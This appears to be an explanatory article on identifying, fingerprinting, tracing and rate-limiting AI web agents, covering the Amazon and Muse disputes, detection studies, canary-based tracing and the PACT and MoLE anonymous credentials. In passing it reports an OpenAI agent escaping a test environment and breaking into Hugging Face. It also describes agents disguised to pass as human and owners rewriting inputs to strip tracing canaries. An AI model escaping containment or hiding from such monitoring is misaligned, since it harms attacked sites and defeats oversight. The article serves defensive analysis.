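**Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials.** Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because these go into secure storage that lets the agent use them without seeing them. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* adds that Muse can pay with a single-use card number generated by Link, a service from the payments company Stripe.

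Meta's answer and Amazon's complaint can both be true. If the model never receives a password, a malicious web page cannot trick it into revealing one. But Meta still stores the password, so a breach at Meta could expose it, and a logged-in agent can open the customer's order history without having the password. Meta says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent, called Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends online, but Amazon cannot verify these safeguards itself.

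The August ruling may help Meta less than it helped Perplexity. Muse is a hosted agent, so Meta would struggle to argue that only the customer's computer contacts Amazon. A court might still decide that the customer, rather than Meta, accesses the site. Amazon has declined to say whether it will sue.

### Why operators hesitate to name their agents

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to leave on request, and identification makes the second requirement easy to enforce. Smith observed that a user-agent string would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant. An operator that expects a site to refuse its agent therefore has little reason to identify it, especially if the site sells a competing agent, as Amazon does.

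Operators that identify their agents have not reliably gained access to websites. OpenAI publishes the names and addresses of its crawlers and agents, yet Amazon blocked ChatGPT's shopping research tool in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to a September 2026 TechSpot headline, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*. Perplexity left out the identifying text and won its appeal. Another operator comparing these outcomes could reasonably decide not to identify its agents.

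Sites have reasons other than rivalry to refuse agents. An agent with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can, and if it orders the wrong suitcase, the shop may have to deal with the return and the complaint. Detecting undeclared agents also costs money. But the remedy for most of these problems is to identify the agent and limit what it may do. For example, a shop could let an identified agent search freely but ask the customer to confirm each purchase.

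Better identification would not, however, restore lost advertising revenue. The analyst Eric Seufert argues, in a post cited by PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, that retailers want to control the customer relationship and make money from their data through advertising. He grouped Amazon with Shopify, which has since enabled Meta's agent protocol, Poppy, for all its merchants. A retailer's interest in keeping agents out can therefore change when the terms change.

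Perplexity's argument about user choice also doesn't explain why a customer's right to use an assistant should make the assistant unidentifiable. Someone who sends a friend to a shop doesn't normally need the friend to pretend to be them. The practical reason to pretend is that the shop would otherwise turn the friend away, but that is an argument for protecting access and doesn't by itself justify concealment.

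Digital rights groups focused on a narrower point in the appeal. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting Perplexity (Karr, Krishnan and Abdo, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*) and urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). The EFF filed a brief with Mozilla and others, and Smith used that brief's description of how Comet works. Associations of retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs.

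Keeping the hacking laws narrow protects people from prosecution for using an agent, but it does not oblige a shop to serve that agent. Smith wrote that an injunction would impair consumer choice, but the ruling still leaves Amazon free to detect and block Comet by technical means.

Operators would need some assurance that a site will not refuse an agent merely for identifying itself or for coming from a competitor; otherwise, identification would not be worth the risk. A site could, for example, promise to admit any identified agent that respects published limits, and to give reasons when it refuses one. An independent party would have to hear complaints, since a site that wanted to exclude a rival could always cite security. Amazon's clause contains no such promise and lets Amazon tell any agent to leave, whatever the agent has done.

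### Amazon and Meta negotiate

Meta may instead get access by agreement. Meta and Amazon have held several rounds of talks about connecting Muse to Amazon's store, according to a Fortune report of 25 November summarised in UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. The main issues are how Muse would display search results and what would happen to advertising, which brings in $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of Amazon's annual revenue. Amazon also worries about weaker ties with its customers. *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration* (Jolyen, 2026) adds that Amazon is concerned about complaints when the agent orders the wrong thing.

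These subjects go well beyond the text missing from Muse's requests. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that few customers bought through outside agents because the experience was not yet better than going directly to the retailer. He later said Amazon could admit such agents in return for a "fair exchange of value". Security may still matter to Amazon, but if it were the only objection, a price would not be relevant.

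Meta has much to offer Amazon. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October, and it already has shopping partnerships with Walmart, Best Buy and Instacart. Any deal would probably need approval from both chief executives, and neither company has announced a date. A start-up with a few thousand users can't offer anything comparable. Amazon can turn it away without giving a reason, even if it puts its name in every request as the Agent Terms require.

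## Detecting and tracing agents that do not identify themselves

Signatures, verified-agent lists and Amazon's naming rule identify only agents whose operators take part. Sites can still recognise some of the others, as Amazon did with Muse. The main technique is fingerprinting, which compares a visitor's technical traits and behaviour with those of known software. The airline can use a fingerprint to tell which program is visiting, but it may need help from the company that hosts the agent's AI model to learn who is responsible for the agent.

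### Fingerprints in three layers

A website can start collecting evidence about an unsigned visitor before it sends a page. When the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and this list differs between browsers and versions. The website can condense the list into a short code and compare it with the codes of known programs. The IP address is of limited help, even with hosted agents. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) that visits from the hosted version of Browser Use, a popular agent tool, came through 35 networks, and only 2% of the addresses belonged to hosting companies.

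Once a page has loaded, a script can read properties of the browser, such as the screen size, the fonts and the number of processor cores. Hosted agents often run on identical virtual machines, so these values repeat. Fayolle and colleagues recorded a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 cores for ChatGPT Agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports the same values from separate tests.

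The script can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Browser Use left about 5 milliseconds between keystrokes, and ChatGPT Agent pasted its text all at once. People typed much more slowly and less evenly. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked instead of moving across the page as a person's does.

### Three studies of agent fingerprints

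Wang and colleagues built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They ran 1,000 sessions with each of seven agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used seven web pages with small puzzles, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. They ran six agents 30 times each: the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plus AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. Thirty people and three ordinary crawlers also visited the pages.

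Fayolle's team wanted to know what a site can learn from a single request, so they left out behaviour. They sent ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, Skyvern and older automation tools to their test sites, and also visited the sites themselves, which gave them 1,383 usable visits.

Each of the three teams trained a classifier on some of its recordings and tested it on the rest. The classifiers had to distinguish agents from people and identify which agent was visiting. The table gives their F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when a classifier misses an agent's visits or attributes another visitor's to it.

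| Evidence | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Not used | Not used | 0.540 |
| Encrypted connection | Not used | 0.744 | 0.415 |
| Request headers | Not used | 0.790 | Counted with browser properties |
| Timing of requests | Not used | 0.852 | Not used |
| Browser properties | 0.822 | Not used | 0.931 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 0.999 | 1.000 | Not used |
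| Everything together | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

Local agents are harder to recognise from the connection alone. Fayolle's classifier, using the address and the encryption data, identified every hosted agent but confused local ones. Browser properties resolved most of these cases. Hosted agents can also resemble each other. In Kang and colleagues' data, the agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nearly identical connections and headers but differed in behaviour. A classifier that used only the connection or only the headers never identified Google's correctly.

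Behaviour takes time to observe, however. Wang's combined classifier needed about a minute to reach its best performance. Behaviour alone needed about three minutes, and most agents had finished the task by then. Kang's team reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. An airline could therefore use an early guess to decide whether to ask for a login, and wait for better evidence before blocking anyone.

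### Mistakes, new tasks and new versions

These near-perfect scores come from test data that closely resembled the training data. Kang's 30 human visitors all used a researcher's laptop, so the network layers partly learned to recognise that laptop. When the team removed the features most likely to reveal the source, the encryption score for people fell from 0.966 to 0.836. Fayolle's human visits came from two computers, both running Linux.

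Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third, unfamiliar one. The score for behaviour alone fell as low as 0.63, while the combined score stayed above 0.93. The classifier also cannot identify an agent that was missing from its training data.

For a shop, the most serious mistake is flagging a person as an agent, and the samples are too small to rule this out. Wang's combined classifier made no mistakes, but it was tested on only about 109 human sessions, so its true error rate on people could still be about 2.7%. Suppose the airline's traffic resembles HUMAN Security's, with about half of visits from people and 2% from agents. Of 10,000 visits, 5,000 would come from people and 200 from agents. A 2.7% error rate would flag 135 of the human visits, including some from customers whose password managers fill in forms without keystrokes.

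A detector that can only answer "human" or "bot" can mistake AI agents for humans. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors with only those two labels, and three of them labelled 30% to 39% of agent sessions human. Adding "agent" as a third label eliminated these errors. But all the agent sessions came from Claude driving Chrome through one kind of automation, and the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell those activities apart.

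None of the three fingerprinting studies tested its classifier on later versions of the agents, where it would probably perform worse. Fayolle's team saw several tools change during a four-month project. The studies also recorded different behavior from the same products. Skyvern typed short texts key by key in Wang's tests but produced no keystrokes in Kang's. OpenAI's agent pasted text in Wang's tests and typed it character by character in Kang's. A site would have to collect new recordings and retrain its classifier whenever an agent changed.

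Some agents also try to pass as people. Fayolle's team found that the "stealth" settings of two tools often made the tools easier to detect, because the altered properties contradicted each other. More thorough disguises can work; *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that Wang's published classifier labelled deliberately disguised agents as human.

Ready-made defences did worse than the research classifiers. When Wang and colleagues switched on both AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception, Manus, is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves. The comparison favours the researchers' classifier, because they had trained it on the same agents and did not test Cloudflare's paid products. Fayolle and colleagues tested nine set-ups, including CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's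 free tools. OpenClaw and one configuration of Claude for Chrome got past all nine.

Fingerprinting also reduces people's privacy, because the same signals identify them. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users in which people lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of browsing.

### From the software to its owner

Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the software. Anyone can download Browser Use, so the airline could learn that an attack used it and still not know whom to complain to.

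In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its own test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic identified OpenAI.

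Their paper, first released in May 2026, proposes a way to make that connection deliberately. Most capable agents send what they read to a model on the servers of an AI vendor, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which can log it under the customer's account. The airline sees what the agent does on its site, which the vendor does not, but it can't see the account. If a distinctive piece of text, which the researchers call a canary, passes through the agent, it can appear in both the airline's and the vendor's records.

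Suppose an unidentified agent keeps trying stolen cards at the airline.

1. The airline reports the agent to an authority with an established relationship with AI vendors. This could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company.
2. The authority invents a reference, say OSL-7T4K9Q, and the airline puts it in the next error message it shows the agent. The airline's server records the time at which the agent loads the message.
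3. The agent's software passes the message to its model to decide what to do next. The vendor logs this input with the time, the session and the account.
4. The authority doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, so it sends the reference and a narrow time window to each likely one.
5. The vendors search the inputs they received in that window. One finds the reference, and with it the account.
6. That vendor can warn the account's owner or suspend the account. It can also give the owner's details to the authority where the law allows.

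The method's main advantage over voluntary schemes is that the owner doesn't have to register, sign requests or agree to anything. But the authority must put text where the agent will read it. The airline can easily do this while the agent is on its site. If the agent has moved on, the authority has to predict where it will go next, and Chocron and colleagues have not fully tested that case.

### When the owner tries to hide

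A code like OSL-7T4K9Q works very well if the agent passes text on unchanged. In the paper's first version, the vendor's search found nearly all such codes in simulated conversations, with almost no false matches. But the agent's owner can have other software rewrite everything before the model sees it, and only about a fifth of the codes survived that rewriting.

For such owners, the researchers use canaries based on meaning. For example, a web page can read like a travel company's or a charity's, or a person on the phone can keep returning to one topic. Rewriting is less likely to remove these traits, because the agent needs much of the same content to do its job. The vendor uses a classifier to look for them. Any single trait also occurs in many innocent sessions, so the authority secretly draws *k* traits from a list of *n*, and the vendor reports a match only if it finds at least *m*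 of them.

In one test, the list had 28 traits, the authority drew 7 and a match required 5. An owner therefore escapes if at least 3 of the 7 disappear. If the owner's software always removes the same *s* traits without knowing the draw, and the vendor detects all the others, the probability of escape is:

```
P(escape) = sum over j = 3 to 7 of  C(s, j) × C(28 − s, 7 − j) / C(28, 7)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An owner who removes 7 traits has a 22% chance of escape, and one who removes 14 has an 81% chance. The secret draw therefore offers limited protection by itself, and the method also depends on the removal harming the agent.

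The evidence for that harm is mixed. When filtering software searched for identifying codes, the agent's success rate on hacking exercises fell from 51% to 9%, because the software also removed information the agent needed. Rewriting to remove traits had a smaller and less consistent effect. In one comparison, the agent did slightly better with the rewriting that drew on the most knowledge than with no rewriting, though each rate came from only 28 sessions.

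### How well tracing worked

Chocron and colleagues tested conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. The figures for conversations and web pages below come from the first version of their paper, and those for hacking exercises from a later revision:

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Found, no rewriting | Found after rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
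| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 5 of 7 | 100% | 96.9% | 3.8% |

The rewriting software behind these figures had no information about which traits the authority had drawn. Another test, in the hacking exercises, used software that had the whole list and changed each trait it found into another. The vendor still found 84.4% of the sessions. The same approach reduced detection more in conversations, where the authority used nine traits. The vendor found 92% of the conversations if it required two matches, but only 47% if it required four.

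At a vendor's scale, these rates would produce many false matches. If a million innocent sessions fall within the time window, a false-match rate of 1% would wrongly flag 10,000 of them, and 3.8% would flag 38,000. Even the web result is consistent with several hundred false matches, because a test on 7,000 pages can't rule out a rate of 0.04%. The proposal is for the vendor to rank the candidates and have people review them, without automatic penalties. An authority could also repeat the exercise and look for an account that matches each time. An exact code avoids false matches if it is long enough to be unique, so the method is much stronger against careless owners than against those who hide.

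Searching for codes should take a manageable amount of computing, because the work depends on the number of sessions in the window, not the size of the vendor's whole log. In a benchmark with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. It roughly halved when the text was searched in the numerical form that models use, which vendors already store. The benchmark did not include a log as large as a large vendor would have. Searching for traits takes more computing, since the vendor has to run a classifier on every session in the window, and the benchmark did not measure how much more.

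### Logs, requests and safeguards

The protocol works only if vendors keep their customers' inputs to the model for at least a short time. A vendor that has promised a business customer not to store its inputs would have none of them to search. Longer retention would help when investigations are slow, but it would also expose more private material to theft and other demands for access. Because the airline knows to the second when the agent read the canary, a short retention period could be enough if the authority asks quickly.

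Someone must also decide who counts as an authority. Under the proposal, vendors would accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number, record them for audit and keep them secret from the account's owner. But no rule yet defines a legitimate basis or requires vendors to answer, whereas American telephone companies must respond to a robocall traceback within 24 hours. A company's abuse team could qualify as an authority, although it may have a commercial interest in the answer. For example, a shop could use tracing to learn that a price-checking bot belongs to Consumer Reports by describing the bot as an attack.

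An independent body could review requests before they reach a vendor and require evidence of harm. Vendors could act against an account without naming its owner and disclose the name only after a court order. It makes sense to keep a request secret from the owner during an investigation, but an owner who never learns of it cannot contest it.

A match shows that an account's model received the canary, but not that the account attacked the airline. Other people's agents may also read a canary on a public page, and anyone who copies the text elsewhere can create further matches. The airline can reduce this risk by showing each canary to only one visitor. The vendor should still compare the rest of the session with the airline's logs before it acts.

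The account may also belong to an intermediary. If agent.example buys its model from a vendor, the search leads to agent.example, which then has to find the user in its own records. Trusted Agent Delegation's proposed duty to act on abuse reports would help with this step. Tasks that pass between several agents are harder to trace. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records the last agent's call but omits the agent that started the task. China is building a more direct route, which *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes as a path from an agent's action to a legal person, subject to due process.

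The protocol assumes the vendor is honest, but a vendor may not want to lose a large customer or admit its own fault. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have been searching its logs for its own agent.

### Agents with no vendor to ask

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on the owner's machines. Tracing is possible if the owner rents a downloadable model from a hosting service such as OpenRouter, because the service has accounts and can keep logs. If the model runs on the owner's computer, only the owner has the logs.

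The researchers argue that this leaves out fewer attackers than one might think, because hosted models are convenient and more capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and one person who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Both attackers would have left records with a vendor.

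Their own experiments weaken this argument. The agent in the hacking exercises ran on Qwen 3.5 9B, a downloadable model small enough to run on one powerful graphics card, and it solved 46% of the unmarked exercises. Most of these were easy, but trying stolen cards on a checkout page is easy too. If vendors routinely answered tracing requests, people planning such abuse would also have a new reason to run their own models. The airline would still have its fingerprints and the slower methods investigators already use, such as following network records and payments.

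## PACT and MoLE: limiting abuse without identifying the visitor

Signatures, registries and tracing all try to establish who is behind an agent. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argue in *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* that websites often don't need to know, because bots cause harm by operating at scale. One advertisement posted under a news article is a nuisance, but 100,000 posted by a program can make the comments useless. A site could prevent this kind of abuse without learning anybody's name if it could limit every visitor to a reasonable number of requests.

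A limit works only if visitors can't easily return under a new identity. Sites therefore tie limits to something scarce, such as an email address or a phone number, which also lets them track people. An anonymous credential separates limiting from tracking. It is a cryptographic token that lets visitors prove a property, such as being within a limit, without revealing who they are.

### Ten searches without a name

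Suppose the airline allows each customer ten fare searches a day. Under a protocol called Privacy Pass, a customer can log in once to collect ten single-use tokens and then search without logging in.

1. The customer's browser picks ten long random numbers and disguises each one.
2. The airline checks that the customer hasn't already collected today's tokens, and signs the ten disguised numbers.
3. The browser removes the disguises. The signatures are now valid for the original numbers, which the airline has never seen.
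4. For each search, the browser sends one number and its signature. The airline checks the signature, makes sure the number isn't on its list of used numbers, and adds it to the list.
5. For an eleventh search, the browser has no unused number left. If it repeats an old one, the airline finds the number on its list and refuses.

The disguise works by arithmetic with remainders. In this toy version, everyone knows 33 and 3, but only the airline knows 7. The airline signs a number by raising it to the power 7 and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 3 and again keeping the remainder, which should be the original number.

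```
The browser picks a number and a disguise:   17 and 2
It sends the disguised number:               17 × 2³ = 136, remainder 4
The airline signs it:                        4⁷ = 16384, remainder 16
The browser removes the disguise:            16 / 2 = 8
Later, the airline checks 17 and 8:          8³ = 512, remainder 17
```

The airline signed 4 and later receives 17 and 8. It can't link these to the 4, because other numbers, disguised differently, would also have produced 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

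Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes several drawbacks of single-use tokens. Issuing each one takes about half a kilobyte of data. A customer can't safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare numbers. Sites also can't take tokens back, so if the third search looks like part of an attack, the airline can refuse it, but the customer still has seven tokens.

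A newer scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), replaces the ten tokens with one credential that has a hidden balance of ten. With each search, the browser proves that the balance is at least one, and the airline sends back a replacement credential with the balance reduced by one. The airline can cut the customer off by not sending a replacement.

The balance has to stay hidden, because otherwise the airline could give one customer an unusual balance and recognise it later. The browser therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a balance of 12, the browser proves that it holds binary digits (1100) that represent the balance, without disclosing them.

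This flexibility requires more computation for each request. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took about 1.8 milliseconds to check and renew an ACT credential, compared with 0.04 milliseconds to check a single-use RSA token. Issuing an ACT credential worth 1,000 requests took only 0.25 milliseconds, whereas issuing each RSA token took 2.7. An ACT credential also works for only one request at a time, which could slow an agent that opens many pages at once.

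### The browser makers join in

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the shop platform Shopify. The makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox committed to developing the protocol and submitting it for standardisation. Engineers had sketched the design in May at a workshop in Cloudflare's London office. According to Schlesinger (2026), who works at Google, their highest priority was to spare people repeated checks. The group thought AI agents in browsers should also benefit.

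Dennis Jackson's technical post for Mozilla begins with the CAPTCHAs, login pages and blocks that people face when they browse in a private window or through a VPN, a service that hides a user's IP address. Sites put up these barriers because privacy protections remove the signals used to recognise visitors. Meanwhile, bots now solve CAPTCHAs better than people do. Sites that might allow one person's agent can't distinguish it from mass abuse, so they block both.

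Jackson rejects device attestation, an existing approach in which a phone or computer proves to a site that it runs approved software. Google proposed a version called Web Environment Integrity and abandoned it in 2023. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, combine attestation with Privacy Pass. Jackson credits them with protecting privacy and showing that rate limits work, but objects that they make access depend on hardware and software that a manufacturer controls. Developers of a new browser could struggle to get it approved, and owners could lose control of their own devices.

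PACT would use other scarce things, such as a paid subscription or a long-standing account. A VPN company, for example, knows which of its users pay. If it could vouch for each subscriber without identifying them, a site could limit subscribers individually and would have less reason to block the whole VPN.

### How an anchor vouches for a visitor

Two weeks after the announcement, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare submitted detailed drafts to the IETF. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) defines three roles. The client is the visitor's software. The anchor already has a relationship with the visitor and vouches for them. The moderator sets the limits, and can be the site or a company that works for several sites.

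Suppose the VPN company is the anchor, the airline is its own moderator, and a subscriber searches for a flight to Oslo.

1. The VPN company confirms the subscription and gives the subscriber's browser an endorsement. It signs the endorsement without seeing the final version, as with the disguised numbers.
2. The browser asks the airline for fares. The airline asks for a credential and lists the anchors it accepts, say the VPN company, a newspaper and a bank.
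3. The browser proves that it has an endorsement from one of the three, without revealing which. The airline records the endorsement's serial number so that nobody can redeem it there again.
4. The airline issues a credential with a hidden balance.
5. The browser presents the credential with its next request and receives a replacement.

In web requests, the exchange between browser and airline would look roughly like this:

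```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Mole challenge="(accepted anchors and conditions)",
                       realm="moderator"

GET /flights?to=OSL HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Authorization: Mole credential-request="(proof of endorsement)"

GET /flights?to=OSL HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Authorization: Mole presentation="(proof of sufficient balance)"
```

The proof in the third step shows that the endorsement is valid under the first, second or third key. Each proof also includes a hash of the airline's challenge, so someone who copies the proof can't use it to answer a different challenge.

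*MoLE Protocols* (2026), by the same three engineers, also describes a method that works with documents people may already have, such as a digital driving licence. The browser proves that it holds a valid licence from an accepted issuer without revealing any of the information on it. The issuer doesn't have to change its systems, but an issuer that takes no part doesn't control how many endorsements one person can get.

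### Changing the allowance after bad conduct

The airline can change the balance each time it sees the credential, without learning what the balance is. It might deduct one unit for an ordinary search and five for a request that resembles password guessing, and add units after a long period of normal use. If it is confident it is seeing an attack, it can keep the credential and send nothing back.

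An attacker who loses one credential can redeem another endorsement. Schlesinger and colleagues express the total abuse as X × E, where X is the number of requests an attacker can make before losing a credential and E is the number of endorsements they hold. With 10 requests per credential and 3 endorsements, the attacker gets 30 requests. If the airline accepts 20 anchors and each gives the attacker 4 endorsements, the attacker has 80 endorsements and gets 800 requests. Accepting more anchors lets in more honest visitors but also lets attackers make more requests.

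The airline also can't give a larger starting balance to visitors who used a careful anchor, because the balance would reveal which anchor they used. A visitor whose anchor is a bank has to start with the same balance as one whose anchor only asked for a CAPTCHA. Mozilla expects sites to set the starting balance with the weakest anchor in mind and raise it for visitors who behave well.

Sites that share a moderator also share the limit. A moderator shared by forty airlines could stop an agent that tried one stolen card at each, by lowering the agent's balance after every declined payment until none was left. This makes large moderators more useful than small ones, which favours companies such as Cloudflare that already filter traffic for many sites. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge this risk of centralisation. Each site would choose its own moderator, so it could at least switch to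 another.

### What each party learns

| Party | Can learn | Should not be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | That its customer received an endorsement | Where or when the customer used it |
| Moderator | That some accepted anchor vouched for the visitor, and whether the balance is sufficient | The visitor's name, the anchor, the exact balance, or which requests came from the same visitor |
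| Site with an outside moderator | Whether the visitor meets the moderator's conditions | The same facts that are hidden from the moderator |

The design should keep these facts hidden even if the anchor and the moderator pool their records. But the protection depends on how many people each visitor can be confused with. An airline that accepts only one anchor knows which anchor vouched for each visitor. It could also add invented anchors to its list of accepted ones, or recognise visitors by showing each one a slightly different list. Schlesinger and colleagues want browsers to check that everyone receives the same information, but haven't settled on a method.

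A browser that needs a new credential takes longer to respond, so the airline may guess from the delay that the next request uses the credential it has just issued. The airline could also test a balance repeatedly, deducting one unit each time, and count the tests until one fails. Browsers would therefore have to limit how many tests they answer in one visit.

PACT also does not prevent existing ways of tracking people. The Register made this point in a report that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, and called the promise of no loss of privacy an overstatement. The airline can still connect visits through an IP address, a browser fingerprint or a login, and it needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket. The credential mainly protects people browsing before they buy.

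### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Eric Rescorla, who objected in Montréal to making bots identify themselves, has applied the same anonymous approach to bots. The draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that a bot's operator register with an anchor, which checks the operator against a published policy. One anchor might require a registered company, and another might charge $100. The site learns that an anchor it trusts has approved the bot, but not which of the anchor's customers sent it.

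The proposal borrows its machinery from MoLE but makes different choices:

| | MoLE | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | People, and agents acting for them | Bots, including crawlers |
| Does the site know the anchor? | No, only that the anchor is on its list | Usually, though the proof can hide it |
| Starting allowance | The same for all accepted anchors | Can differ between anchors if the site knows which one vouched |
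| Use of one endorsement | One moderator, in the version with blind signatures | Any number of moderators, once each per period |

Reusable endorsements matter to crawlers because a bot that visits a million separately moderated sites would otherwise have to ask its anchor for a million endorsements. Rescorla and Barnes calculate the endorsement's serial number partly from the moderator's domain name, so that sites can't match the numbers. They point out that MoLE's method for existing documents doesn't appear to do this.

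A shop couldn't use these credentials to single out the Consumer Reports bot that checks prices for anonymous customers. It could still show all bots different prices from those people see if the bots' anchors vouched only for bots, and it might recognise this one by its IP address. The anonymity would also mean that sites gave up control over individual bots. Rescorla and Barnes say their system intentionally doesn't support several uses, including lists of named bots to admit or block and audits of how a particular bot behaves.

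The choice is harder for small operators. One payment to a widely accepted anchor could get a new bot into many sites that had never heard of it, which a signature under Web Bot Auth can't do. But the bot wouldn't build a reputation of its own, even after years of good behaviour, because sites couldn't tell it from the anchor's other customers.

### Who may vouch, and who gets left out

In principle any website can be an anchor, but a moderator must choose which to trust. Because the moderator can't see which anchor vouched for an abusive visitor, it can't easily tell when an anchor is careless. Mozilla concedes that moderators might therefore accept only well-known companies, which would become new gatekeepers. The day after the announcement, a critic at rud.is (2026) warned that PACT could create another "trust oligopoly".

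Mozilla's remedy is to measure anchors in aggregate. Each browser would split a report about its anchor into encrypted parts for separate servers, none of which could read the report alone. Together the servers could calculate, for example, that one anchor's customers caused 40% of the abuse. The plan for an open system relies on this step because a small anchor needs a way to prove that it is careful. However, the section on anchor feedback in the July architecture draft is only a placeholder.

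People without a suitable account would get a CAPTCHA or a login page, as they do now. Mozilla presents this as a safeguard because nobody would be worse off than today, which may be true at first. But if most visitors arrived with credentials, a site could make its other checks much harsher without losing many customers, especially since CAPTCHAs no longer stop bots. People who avoid accounts for privacy, or can't afford subscriptions, would then have more trouble getting in.

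The partners have also not said exactly what should qualify someone. Their announcement refers to sites with strong knowledge of "personhood". *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (Thubron, 2026) notes that this term can include software acting for a person. Under the proposal, however, the system should not exclude particular devices or browsers.

### Buying and selling endorsements

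An endorsement that many sites accept is worth money, so people could open accounts just to collect endorsements and sell them, which rud.is calls token farming. Anonymity makes these sales hard to police because the anchor can't see where its endorsements go and the airline can't tell who sold them.

The drafts try to limit the value of each endorsement sold. Anchors should ration endorsements, which expire after a set period, and a moderator can cut off a buyer who misbehaves. Suppose an endorsement costs five cents and allows ten requests before the moderator stops the buyer. Half a cent per request would make most comment spam unprofitable, because spammers need huge numbers of posts to make a sale, but it would hardly deter someone who resells concert tickets at a profit of fifty dollars each.

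Tying endorsements to a particular device would make them harder to sell. According to rud.is, the partners are likely to do this eventually, which would bring back the hardware attestation that PACT is meant to avoid. A device can hold a secret key without its manufacturer vouching for the software, but a seller who controls the device could still answer requests on a buyer's behalf. Preventing that would require restricting what owners can do with their devices, which Mozilla opposes.

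### Whose allowance does an agent use?

An agent can present its user's credential. The site can't tell from the credential whether the person or the agent sent the request. If the agent misbehaves, the user's balance falls, so the user is accountable for the agent's conduct without giving a name. This particularly suits local agents, because the browser already holds the credential and the agent's maker doesn't have to put a shared signing key on every laptop.

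A hosted agent's operator could instead act as an anchor and vouch for its users. In its 2025 post, Cloudflare gives the example of a platform that allows each user 100 tokens an hour. If the platform were too generous, the token issuer could stop trusting it. With a MoLE credential for each user, the airline could cut off one abusive user of agent.example and keep serving the rest. Trusted Agent Delegation aims for the same result but uses identifiers that can last across visits.

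Sites could still treat agents differently from people. A moderator could require agents to use separate anchors, which would reveal that a visitor was an agent, and could give those visitors a small allowance or none. The credential also wouldn't help with Prince's example of an agent that reads 1,000 restaurant menus to choose one dinner. If each restaurant set its own limit, the agent's single page view would be well within it. A shared moderator could count all 1,000 views, but would then have to decide how many menus an agent may reasonably read for one person.

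### One fraudulent order

Rate limits don't stop harms that take only one request, such as a thief buying a ticket with a stolen card or an agent paying 420 euros when its user allowed 300.

The airline usually can't lower the thief's balance afterwards either. A moderator updates a credential in the same exchange in which the visitor presents it, but the real cardholder may not dispute the payment for weeks. By then the airline can't find the credential, because the system is designed to stop the airline linking that order to any later visit. This kind of moderation works much better for abuse that a site can recognise immediately, such as a burst of failed logins.

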